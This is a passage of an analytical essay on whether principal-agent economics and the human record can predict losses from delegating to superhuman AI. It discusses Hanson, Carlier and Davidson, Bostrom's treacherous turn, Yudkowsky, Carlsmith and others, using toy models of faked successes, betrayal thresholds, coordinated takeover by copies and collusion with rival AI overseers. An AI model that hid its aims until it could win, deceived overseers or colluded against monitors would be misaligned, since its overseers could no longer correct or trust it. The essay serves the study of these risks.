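In March 2023, after ChatGPT had revived the debate, Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk Again* and added rough magnitudes. He gauges how badly people control their organisations by the rents that leaders gain from their positions at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He says these rents are higher in non-profits and publicly held companies than in privately held ones, and that people culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, typically pay more. He argues that competition nevertheless keeps these rents tolerable, even though large organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with any individual.

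Hanson grants that humans might find AI ventures harder to control, because humans would be slower and less competent than the AI systems running them, and culturally distant from those systems. But he thinks that even a two- or fourfold increase in rents "seems tolerable" and would leave people with a rich and growing future. He also expects the world economy eventually to double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. On the earlier arithmetic, one such doubling would make up for a fourfold increase in rents from one seventh, provided that people still owned the ventures. He doesn't derive the factor of two or four from any data, so it is best read as his guess.

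In the same post, Hanson responds to another commenter on Armstrong's reply, who had suggested that more capable agents would mainly widen the spread of outcomes, with bigger successes and more damaging failures. Hanson accepts that some ventures would periodically suffer the equivalent of a coup, but argues that people as a whole would still do fine as long as each venture were only a small part of the economy. His argument depends on ventures failing independently. If many systems failed together, as in Christiano's scenario, spreading the risk across ventures would give little protection.

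*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a response to the March post, rejects the comparison with organisations. It argues that the manageable difficulty of aligning a group of humans is very weak evidence about the difficulty of aligning an AI system far more intelligent than the smartest person or organisation. Hanson would presumably ask for a model here too.

In the Quillette essay a month later, Hanson wrote that the worst failures in the most likely scenario would look like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, and would usually not threaten the rest of the world. He said the economics literature "so far offers no support" for the claim that rents would grow with the difference in intelligence between humans and AI systems. He also argued that people obey the law mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and only secondarily because they are moral. This argument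 helps him answer critics who say that AI systems would lack human morals, but it also makes his case depend more on institutions that can punish AI agents, which he expects law and competition to provide.

Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* reports that in July 2024 Hanson still put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Shapira put it at around 50%. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), Hanson thought AI with general human abilities could be a hundred years away, judging by how slowly machines had been replacing workers.

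Hanson does not appear to have changed his main view or published a new argument about agency losses since the 2019 debate, but his wording has become a little more cautious. In 2019 he suspected that a child ruler would do better with smarter agents. In 2023 he listed human slowness and incompetence as possible obstacles and wrote that the literature "doesn't yet" show differences in intelligence to be an issue. He has argued consistently, in 2019, 2023 and 2024, that people should mostly wait to work on controlling advanced AI until they have concrete systems to learn from, which is easier to accept if such systems are a century away.

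## The view that the human record cannot answer the question

Hanson's case depends on economists having studied agency relations that resemble those between people and superhuman AI systems. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for such studies and found very few. They concluded that the literature provides little evidence about AI catastrophe either way. Their review covers economists' models, not the history of kings and managers, but Hanson's argument also relies mainly on those models.

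### Principals who are weaker than their agents

In most scenarios of AI catastrophe, the agent is much more intelligent than its principal. After extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. When economists limit anyone's rationality in a model, they usually limit the agent's, or both parties' equally. In a typical study, they examine how a capable firm, as the principal, profits from the mistakes of the people it contracts with. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that economists could certainly limit the principal's rationality instead, but have rarely needed to for the questions they study.

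What we can conclude from a failure to find papers depends on how the search was done. When the forum LessWrong featured the review, the person who announced it pointed out that Carlier and Davidson hadn't described their search, so nobody could repeat it or see what it might have missed.

Hanson claimed that some models pair a perfectly rational agent with a boundedly rational principal, one with limited time, memory or reasoning power, and that these models show no huge added rents. The claim proved hard to check. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson sent a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". When the reader asked again, he added "bounded rationality" to the search and sent three papers. The reader replied that all three limited the rationality of either the agent alone or both parties equally, and that the five review papers cited in Hanson's original post had not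 helped.

Researchers have since built a few models closer to what the reader wanted, and these give Hanson some support. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations*, simulated a principal and an agent over 20 rounds. The outcome of each round depended on the agent's effort and on chance, and both parties used past rounds to estimate how chance would affect the next one. Each party remembered either three rounds or all of them. A principal with a short memory did about as well as one with a full memory, even when her agent remembered everything. The agent did worse when the principal had a short memory, apparently because she offered worse contracts. His own memory made no difference to either of them.

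In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) gave a simulated manager a different weakness. She had to pay for each bit of information she used about a worker's output. As attention became more expensive, she switched to simpler pay schemes and earned less profit, and over some range the worker gained from her inattention. However, her profit fell faster when the worker chose his effort badly than when he chose it well, so a more rational worker did not increase her losses from inattention. Her losses were also limited because she could always pay the worker nothing, which required no attention. In a version with four workers and repeated rounds, a manager who ignored effort got extra work almost for free because the workers were trying to look more talented than they were.

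These results are reassuring only if memory and attention are good stand-ins for intelligence. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021), a related simulation, similarly represents limited intelligence as limited access to information. The agents in the models of Reinwald and colleagues and Mu and colleagues can choose how hard to work, but they can't falsify the output or take over the firm. The models therefore show little sign that cleverer agents are better at shirking, but they don't test whether cleverer agents would think of something worse.

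### Actions the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. In it, an AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than any human and pursues the simple goal its designers gave it in a way they never intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gives the example of a machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

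The designers in this example are unaware of some of the actions the agent could take. Nearly all principal-agent models leave out this unawareness. They include ordinary uncertainty, in which the principal knows what the agent might do but not what it did.

In the contract with a bonus of 25 and an effort cost of 10, one overlooked fake was enough to ruin the deal. If faking a success costs the agent 1, he earns 24 by faking but only 10 by honest work, so the principal pays 25 without getting a real success.

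If the principal knew about the fake, she would see that no bonus could make him work. For any bonus b, he gets b − 1 by faking and 0.8b − 10 by working, and the first is always larger. She would do best to offer no bonus and let him coast, which still gives a 40% chance of success. With a success worth 100, the outcomes are:

| Situation | What the agent does | What the principal gets |
|---|---|---|
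| The agent is loyal | Works for 10 | 70 |
| Nobody can fake a success | Works for the bonus | 60 |
| The agent can fake, and she knows | Coasts without a bonus | 40 |
| The agent can fake, and she doesn't know | Fakes | −25 |

The agency loss is 10 in the usual model and 95 in the last row. The usual model contains no fakes, so the 10 is not evidence that fakes are rare or difficult. Carlier and Davidson criticise the literature as a whole on the same grounds. Its models rule out the feared accident by assumption, so they provide no evidence that it is unlikely. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett agreed, and told them that anyone could easily write a model in which the principal rewards a fall in carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon sequestration, and ends up paying the agent to kill everyone by some other chemical reaction. He suggested that economists may have neglected such models because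 the conclusion is so immediate.

Small changes to the contract can also reverse the result. If the fake costs 16, the agent works honestly and the principal gets 60. If it costs 14, he fakes and she loses 25. Carlier and Davidson call principal-agent models "brittle" for this reason, and quote the textbook *Contract Theory*, which says economists have "very few general results" about the best form of contract. They therefore expect no single answer to how large AI agents' rents will be. The answers are highly model-dependent, to use King and Zeng's term from statistics.

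Greater ability doesn't necessarily make the agent more likely to fake. If the principal always offers the smallest bonus that would make honest work worthwhile, the agent fakes whenever faking is less than one and a half times as hard as honest work. An agent who found both ten times easier would behave as before. Under this contract, greater ability makes faking more likely only if it makes faking easier by a larger factor than it does honest work. We can't learn from the contract whether that would happen with AI, because the economist chooses how hard each one is.

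### Would better models help?

One of the two papers from the 2020 search, Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), models a principal and an agent who may each be unaware of actions open to themselves or to the other. The principal may also be wrong about what the agent is aware of. She bases her offer on her guess about his awareness, and she can use the contract to tell him about actions he has overlooked. Either party may be surprised after they sign. Zhao also finds that being more aware does not always benefit a party.

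Carlier and Davidson doubted that building more models of this type would reveal much about AI. In one that they describe, a worker can inflate his short-run performance at the expense of his employer's later profits. The worker gains if he knows about this trick, and the employer loses if she is unaware of it, but they thought this was obvious from the assumptions. They also argued that the real disagreement is about whether AI developers will overlook a catastrophic action. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, thinks that a few simple terms in the system's objective would rule out harmful behaviour. A model can't be used to test whether he has overlooked a harmful action, because the modeller has to supply the list of actions, and for a superintelligent system that list would be guesswork.

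A principal may suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what it is. In the bonus contract, let π be the probability she gives to the agent having some fake that she can't name. Her expected payoff is then 60(1 − π) − 25π if she offers the bonus, compared with a safe 40 if she offers nothing, so she should offer it if π is below about 24%. If the fake would also do damage worth 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.2%. She can use the model to decide once she has values for π and the damage, but people disagree about both.

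Carlier and Davidson add that a principal under pressure from rivals, for instance in a war, might accept such a risk even though it leaves humanity worse off in expectation. They think economists would do better to study this as harm to third parties than as an agency problem.

Hanson disagreed about the value of simple models. He said that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions, and gave supply and demand as an example. He also insisted that real agency relations already contain plenty of unawareness. The reviewers replied that the economists they had consulted saw little to learn from unawareness models, though talking to more economists might have revealed more disagreement.

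Later work suggests that Hanson was right about this. Auster and Pavoni (2023), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, study a principal who doesn't know all the available options and an agent who does. They confirm that most earlier research on contracts and unawareness had made the agent the unaware party. In one of their examples, a procurement manager decides which products to mention to his employer. She lists the ones he may buy, and he then learns what the job requires and chooses from the list.

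In a simple version of the model, products vary in price from 0 to 1, the manager's ideal price is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the employer always wants to spend 0.1 less than he does. If she knew every product, she would let him spend up to 0.80. He does best by telling her about every product except those priced between about 0.72 and 0.88. The nearest limits she can then set are 0.72 and 0.88, and she chooses 0.88 because 0.72 would be too restrictive for the jobs that need more. The manager gains by hiding moderate options so that a more extreme one looks reasonable, which is less obvious than the faked success.

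The employer loses surprisingly little from the hidden products. If her loss is measured as the square of the difference between the price she wanted and the price the manager paid, hiding the products raises it by about 10%. If she instead did without his advice and had him buy at the same price every time, her loss would be nearly nine times as large. Her loss is small partly because she and the manager want nearly the same thing, and partly because she names the products he may buy. If she named only the products he may not buy, he could choose any product she had never heard of and would have no reason to tell her about it.

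A list of permitted actions protects only if the agent keeps to it. Carlier and Davidson had already made this objection to the research on such lists, which works out the best list but assumes that the agent can't leave it. For an AI system, such a list would amount to "boxing", or confining what it can do, and people who worry about superhuman AI doubt that it would stay confined.

There is also some evidence that human experts exploit what their clients don't know. Auster and Pavoni report their earlier survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors chose from fewer products, and those products seemed more extreme, as the model predicts. This supports Hanson's claim that unawareness is a normal part of agency relations. But the data are self-reported and don't show that advisers hid anything deliberately.

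Exploitation may be worst where the difference in knowledge is largest. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) models a financial expert who knows of possible developments that an investor hasn't considered. The expert tells her the rest if she already knows most of them, but if she knows few, she tends to let him choose from more projects, which gives him a stronger reason to keep her ignorant. This is one example of what Hanson asked for, a mechanism by which a gap between the parties makes the agency problem harder, although the expert in the model isn't superhuman.

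Neither model comes close to a catastrophe. In the exchange with Hanson, the reviewers' side accepted that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario requires unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary life, and that this counts against the scenario, but said that such unawareness would follow fairly naturally if AI systems suddenly became much more intelligent than people. The argument then depends on how likely such a jump is, which is not a question about agency.

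### What agents do with their rents

Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on unusual agency losses. Hanson read the original post as a forecast of enormous rents, and Carlier and Davidson thought that reading was reasonable. When they asked Christiano, he said that delegation to AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms. He compared AI systems to a rising China, which makes Americans better off unless the two countries come into conflict. He worried that AI systems would grow rich from ordinary rents and compete with humans, who until then had been the only superpower.

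The bonus contract shows how modest rents could add up. Each project gives the principal 60 and the agent a rent of 10, so the agent gets one seventh of the net gain. Suppose the principals spend nine tenths of what they receive and save the rest, while the agents save everything. For each project, the principals add 6 to their savings and the agents add 10. The agents would eventually own more than the principals, even though the principals gained from every contract.

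Principal-agent models stop when the agent has done the work and received his pay, so they leave out any harm he does afterwards. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends his wages on a gun and later shoots his principal. An economist who measured the agency rents in this example would correctly call them modest, because the shooting isn't an agency rent. Modest rents in the literature are therefore compatible with Christiano's scenario, and the literature does not address whether a conflict would follow.

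Hanson and Christiano agree that the size of the rents still matters, since an AI system that earned none would have nothing to accumulate. Carlier and Davidson thought new models could help determine that size. They noted that rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, but that competition between copied systems could reduce them. They also noted that an AI system needs some way to keep what it earns. Systems that people switch off after each use could hardly save anything. Because people would own the AI systems at first, Carlier and Davidson suggested studying what enslaved people managed to earn and keep above subsistence.

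Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised a different objection to the first half of Christiano's scenario. He noted that since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more proxy measures and pursued them harder, yet life has generally improved. This evidence comes from history rather than economists' models, and it counts against a gradual decline caused by bad measures. It has less bearing on the later conflict, because none of those measures came with an agent that could accumulate resources and fight.

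### What follows if the literature is silent

Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it would have looked different if she were wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman agents would cause enormous losses, and then learns that economists usually find modest rents. If economists had a 95% chance of finding this in a world where such agents are safe, and a 90% chance in a world where they are dangerous, her estimate of the danger should fall to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but Carlier and Davidson give good reasons to think economists would be about as likely to find modest rents in either world, because economists chose their models to suit human employees and insurers.

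The lack of models in which intelligent agents ruin their principals is weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning, pessimists can treat the lack of models in which principals keep control of far more intelligent agents only as equally weak evidence of danger. Hanson's demand that the other side carry the burden of argument doesn't help much either, because settling who must argue first doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

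Some researchers are more optimistic about applying economics to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that research on contracts that leave things out can help people understand the alignment problem and look for solutions systematically. Rauba and colleagues go further, arguing that AI safety researchers have been giving new names, such as "deferred subversion", to things economists had already defined. Both may be right without contradicting Carlier and Davidson. A theory can help a developer decide what to monitor or reward, as the comparison between permitted and forbidden lists does, even if it can't predict how much she will lose.

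The human record also extends beyond the economic literature. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for strange situations in the past that resemble the strange ones people predict. The two proposed starting with military security, where guards and other protectors have killed kings and national leaders. Carlier and Davidson thought these cases were closer to many AI scenarios than the usual principal-agent model, and wanted to know what made such betrayals more likely and how rulers had protected themselves.

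## The view that superhuman agents fail in new ways

People who expect superhuman AI agents to fail in new ways think that much of the history of delegation is ambiguous, because most human agents never had the option of taking everything from their principals. Their good behaviour doesn't show what an agent with that option would do. A guard who protects a king for twenty years, for example, may be loyal, or he may never have had a chance to kill the king and get away with it.

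### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a period in which AI systems become safer as they improve. Driverless cars have fewer accidents, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world, and it seems safer as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to explain why so many earlier warnings were wrong. When the researchers let the system out, it causes a disaster.

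In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own goals without warning once it is strong enough to win. More intelligence at first makes the system safer, because it gets better at cooperating, but makes it more dangerous once it is strong enough to win.

The system may have planned this all along. Bostrom adds that it need not want to survive. If it expects its programmers to give the next system a similar goal, it might stage a reassuring malfunction and let them shut it down so that they trust its successor more.

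A system could also turn without having planned to deceive anyone. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For years the best it can do is answer his questions well and earn him money. Then, with its goal unchanged, it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) focuses on the new options that more capable systems gain. He argues that some problems may first appear when a system is already dangerous. For example, a system can only seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers once it expects to succeed. He writes that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems but not from a mistake that kills everyone, so they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

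Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide AI development into Before, when the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After, when it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Their online supplement compares testing an AI in the Before period with letting a colleague play dictator of a town to see whether he would make a good dictator. The townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army that could intimidate parliament. As a Lawfare review noted, Yudkowsky and Soares aren't worried about any AI system that exists today.

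### When betrayal pays

A simple inequality shows how a long run of good behaviour can end abruptly. An agent who betrays his principal gains G if he gets away with it and loses P if he doesn't. Let q be his chance of getting away with it, and V the value of staying loyal, which depends partly on how long he expects to last. Betrayal pays if

qG − (1 − q)P > V, which means q > (V + P)/(G + P)

With G = 100, P = 200 and V = 10, the threshold is 210/300, or 0.70.

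Suppose the economist's 400 records cover agents whose q ranged from 0.05 to 0.65, all of whom stayed loyal. Even the agent with the highest q would have lost 5 on average by betraying, whereas he gained 10 by staying loyal. She would fit a flat line at zero betrayals and predict that an agent with q = 0.75 would also stay loyal. But he would betray, because betraying would gain him 25 on average.

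The number of betrayals stays at zero across her range, even though the agents' incentive to betray rises steadily. The expected payoff from betrayal rises by 30 for every 0.10 increase in q, from −185 at the bottom of the range to −5 at the top. She could predict the threshold if she could measure q, G and P, but she can't predict it by counting betrayals.

In this example, behaviour can change all at once while ability and q both rise smoothly. Yudkowsky makes this point to critics who think he is predicting a sudden leap in ability. In a comment on the book, he wrote that continuous motion between Before and After "does not change the need to generalize across them".

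Human agents face the same inequality, and for some guards and generals it has favoured betrayal. But Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that no human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. Every individual human's q for taking over the world is therefore close to zero. Past coups show that people act on the inequality, but none of the people involved were near the threshold for trying to take over the whole world.

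The example also assumes that all 400 agents want the same things and judge their chances correctly. If what they want differs, the principal gets warnings, because an agent who values success at 400 instead of 100 betrays once q exceeds 0.35. Mistakes also give the principal warnings. Suppose agents' errors in estimating q follow a bell curve, and agents betray whenever their estimate is above 0.70. The table shows how many would attempt betrayal if the standard deviation of their errors were 0.10 or 0.02.

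| True chance of success | Attempts with errors of 0.10 | Attempts with errors of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.003% | practically none |
| 0.50 | 2% | practically none |
| 0.60 | 16% | practically none |
| 0.65 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 99% |

If agents judge their chances badly, their principals would see some failed betrayals long before most agents turned, but if agents judge well, their principals would see almost nothing until q was very close to the threshold. Superhuman agents would presumably judge well, and copies of one AI system would probably want the same things. Both traits would make warnings less likely than they are with humans, though the systems that come just before superhuman ones might still judge badly.

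An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon might also attempt betrayal early, because it has little to lose. If V is 0 and P is 10, betrayal is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.09. In the discussion under a critical review, one of the book's defenders agreed that an AI might gamble on a 10% chance of takeover and so give people a warning. But he thought that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation.

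### New options, unjudgeable work and many copies

An agent can also cause a new kind of failure by finding an action its principal can't conceive of. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied its design without understanding why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know. He expects an AI to find similar regularities in human psychology, which people understand poorly.

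Whether this produces a jump depends on how the harmful options are distributed. Suppose an agent discovers 100 tricks, one at a time, as its ability grows, and each causes the principal a loss of 1. Her total loss rises steadily to 100. If there is only one trick and it causes a loss of 100, she loses nothing until the agent finds it. A system that thinks of electrodes would presumably have thought of flattery and of hiding bad news first, so the sponsor might get a warning. But the developers might train the flattery away and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. Yudkowsky expects some problems to return at higher intelligence after a first patch has suppressed them.

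He also expects many problems to appear late. If systems begin deceiving their developers at about the average time for an alignment problem of superintelligence to appear, around half of these problems will first appear after that. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replies that this hardly changes the odds, because developers who fail to solve deception are doomed anyway, and those who solve it can then study the other problems. His reply works if deception has a solution that keeps working as systems improve.

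When the principal can't judge the agent's work, losses are more likely to rise steadily. Yudkowsky argues that an AI capable of some enormous task would use facts people don't know, so people couldn't work out everything its plan would do. Christiano answers that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. Both could be right about different kinds of work. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, but a finance minister may be unable to check an economic plan without trying it.

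Each piece of work can have its own threshold. If careless work saves the agent 10, loses it 40 when the principal notices, and V is 0, the agent does better by being careless once the chance of going unnoticed exceeds 0.80. Tasks would reach their thresholds at different times, so the total loss would rise gradually. The principal could still be surprised by it, because her records don't include losses she can't recognise.

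Many copies acting together could produce the sharpest jump. Suppose 100 copies of an AI agent guard the gold mine, and an attempt by n of them succeeds with probability n/100. With the original values of G, P and V for each copy, betrayal is worthwhile only if at least 71 take part. A copy that expects to act alone therefore stays loyal, but if 71 copies can count on one another, they all betray. Gaining a way to coordinate can thus raise the number of traitors from zero to 71, even if the copies become no more capable.

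Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent systems would find a way to cooperate even if they had different goals. He imagines an AI that wants paperclips and checks designs by another AI, which wants staples. The designer could promise the checker half the universe for approving a harmful design, if the checker could verify the promise by examining the designer's code. He expects 20 superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humans, who can't reason reliably about such code.

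The agents might not need to coordinate to disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four forms. In the unilateral form, a single AI has this ability. In the coordination form, several AIs have it together and are able to coordinate. In the short-term and long-term correlation forms, AIs would disempower humanity if enough of them sought power within a short or a long period, even without a shared plan. A war, or seeing one AI make an attempt, could lead many of them to seek power at once.

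Suppose ten agents each have a 1% chance of turning on their principals in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten turn in the same month is one in 10^20. If they are copies that react identically to the same events, the chance is 1%. Hanson's argument about coups in individual ventures would therefore be much weaker if the ventures all used copies of one system.

### Does the agent want to betray?

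The inequality doesn't show that any agent will betray its principal. In the first example, an agent that values a takeover at less than 10 stays loyal even if the takeover is certain to succeed. The agent's choice therefore depends on G, and we can learn very little about G from its behaviour below the threshold. Carlsmith says that once an AI can take over, the outcome depends on how it chooses and no longer on what options it has.

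Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that training will produce the wrong goals. He points out that natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving offspring, but humans did not end up with this as their goal and later invented contraception. Christiano finds this a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though their friendliness might break down at abilities far beyond that range.

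Bad goals also come in different kinds. A commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work the first time only if failure would produce a schemer, an AI that hides its aims while it seeks power. An AI that games its scores or misunderstands its task might do a lot of damage, but people would probably survive and could correct it. On this view, the danger of a failed attempt at alignment depends largely on how likely it is to produce a schemer.

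How much good behaviour should reassure people depends on how often a disloyal agent would slip and reveal itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI agent is disloyal, and it then completes 10,000 tasks without any sign of disloyalty. If a disloyal agent would never slip before it could win, their estimate should stay at 20%. If it would slip once in 1,000 tasks on average, independently each time, their estimate should fall to about 0.001%. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* and the comments beneath it that a series of increasingly capable AIs is highly unlikely to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. That seems right for systems that often make mistakes, but it becomes less reassuring as they improve.

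If a scheming AI never reveals its aims, data from weak systems can't distinguish it from a loyal one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having no testable theory. *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replies that AIs might not attempt a takeover unless they know they can succeed. This is a reasonable explanation for the missing evidence, but it isn't evidence that the AIs want to take over.

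Researchers can test part of the theory by making an AI believe that it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would settle much, because such an opportunity is hard to fake and researchers would need an untested theory of the AI's mind to infer from the simulation what it would do with a real one. The test would still be better evidence than more records of agents that knew they couldn't win.

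### Gradual change with warnings

Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from failures before it. He sees no need for training to cross a drastic gap between low and high intelligence, because developers can keep training systems as they gradually become more intelligent. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, since training favours systems that do impressive things. He expects that before an AI can build the molecular machines Yudkowsky fears, other systems will have done something only slightly less impressive.

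In the same post, however, Christiano says there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time.

Barak objects that the book assumes a sharp line between AI and superintelligence. In its story, a system called Sable develops its own goals during a single burst of computing. Barak expects a sequence of models, each slightly more capable than the last and in charge of more of the world's work. He thinks people could see disloyal tendencies grow or shrink from one model to the next. If people still failed, it would be because they had "many shots and missed them all". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* applies the same idea to AI systems, which could start by building slightly more capable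 successors that people can still trust.

A long sequence of small steps can still be risky. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its loyalty, loyalty has an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations and a 37% chance of surviving 100. Gradualists can answer that this calculation ignores repairs, since people would notice and fix some of the failures. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* says that gradual and predictable progress could still end in a jump to superintelligence if nobody stops at systems that can do research on their own.

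In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object to more of the scenario. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. According to a summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from building applications and from adopting them, and expect the large effects on society to come slowly. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

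On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, q in the inequality depends on what people have put an agent in charge of as well as on its ability. If organisations hand over responsibilities slowly, q rises slowly, and the organisations have time to react.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* suggests that profits and an arms race between the United States and China could speed up adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption would also produce the kind of long, reassuring record that Bostrom's story begins with. The extra time helps only if people use it to learn what the agents want or to keep q low.

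Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He writes that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust him with a billion, even if he is the same person and no smarter, because he can judge when it is a good time to steal. He also describes NASA's Mars Observer, which engineers built with experience of earlier probes and an excellent knowledge of physics. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapours leaking into the feed lines over eleven months in space, a problem that tests on Earth hadn't reproduced.

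His other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built using the lessons of the First World War. France had years to prepare for the attack, but once German troops began crossing the border, it had only days to respond. Although the troops crossed one battalion after another, France couldn't build new defences before the next one arrived. Gradual change helps only if people can correct their mistakes faster than the situation gets worse.

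The comments under the essay show how narrow the disagreement is. Several readers argued that Yudkowsky's critics had answered a claim he doesn't make, that people can't learn anything from weaker AI. Others replied that the remaining dispute is about how much would carry over to stronger AI, which historical analogies can't determine. Carlsmith had similarly noted in 2024 that people sometimes get difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by learning from similar situations with lower stakes. The worry about AI is that they may be unable to learn enough that way.

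### Rivals and overseers

The inequality assumes that nobody as able as the agent is trying to stop it. Suppose an agent would succeed 90% of the time if unopposed, and a rival AI would block half of those successes. With the rival opposing it, q is 0.45, well below the threshold of 0.70, so the agent stays loyal. But the agent could offer the rival half of the prize, which would reduce G to 50 for each of them and raise the threshold to 0.84. With the rival's help, q would return to 0.90, and both would expect to gain more by betraying than by staying loyal.

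Carlsmith thinks that people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, and that they might succeed. However, they might have to rely on other powerful AIs to defend against hackers or supervise work that humans can't understand, and those AIs might then be able to take over together. People could reduce the danger by using AI tools that aren't agents, building defences that humans can verify, and cutting the channels AIs could use to plot together. Even without a shared plan, though, AIs could still act on the same opportunity at the same time. He expects people to recover more easily from two attempts six months apart than from two within days of each other.

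Yudkowsky replies that people would also have to get a system of rival superintelligences right the first time. One commenter asked whether the AI faces the same problem, since its first takeover attempt could also fail. Another answered that each side in a war has only one try, and the winner just has to make fewer mistakes than the loser. That commenter also doubted that defeating one takeover attempt would prevent later ones for long.

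## How wide human ability is, and how far agents have surpassed their principals

Yudkowsky thinks that people differ very little in intelligence on any scale that includes superhuman minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008, he says that people usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. On the line he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and minds with brains the size of planets are far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic tweaks, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When Yudkowsky showed this line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

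If Yudkowsky is right, the range of ability among human agents covers almost none of the scale. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares people's achievements rather than their brains and concludes that the human range is wide relative to the space below it. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. By comparison, the fastest runners cover 100 metres only about twice as fast as mediocre ones.

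Chess has a more precise measure. AI Impacts puts human ratings at roughly 800 for a beginner and 2800 for the world champion. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated D points below his opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

| Rating difference | Weaker player's expected points per game |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 |
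| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 |

The formula implies that a beginner who played the world champion ten times a day would score one point about every 27 years on average. Nobody has tested this. The estimate comes from linking the results of games between beginners and slightly better players, between those players and better ones, and so on up to the champion.

How widely human ability appears to vary also depends on the task. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, the beginner would score about 0.25 points per game against the champion. That score corresponds to a difference of only 190 rating points, although neither player's skill would have changed. Agents whose results depend heavily on luck, such as generals, may therefore look more alike in skill than they are.

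### Wide below, unknown above

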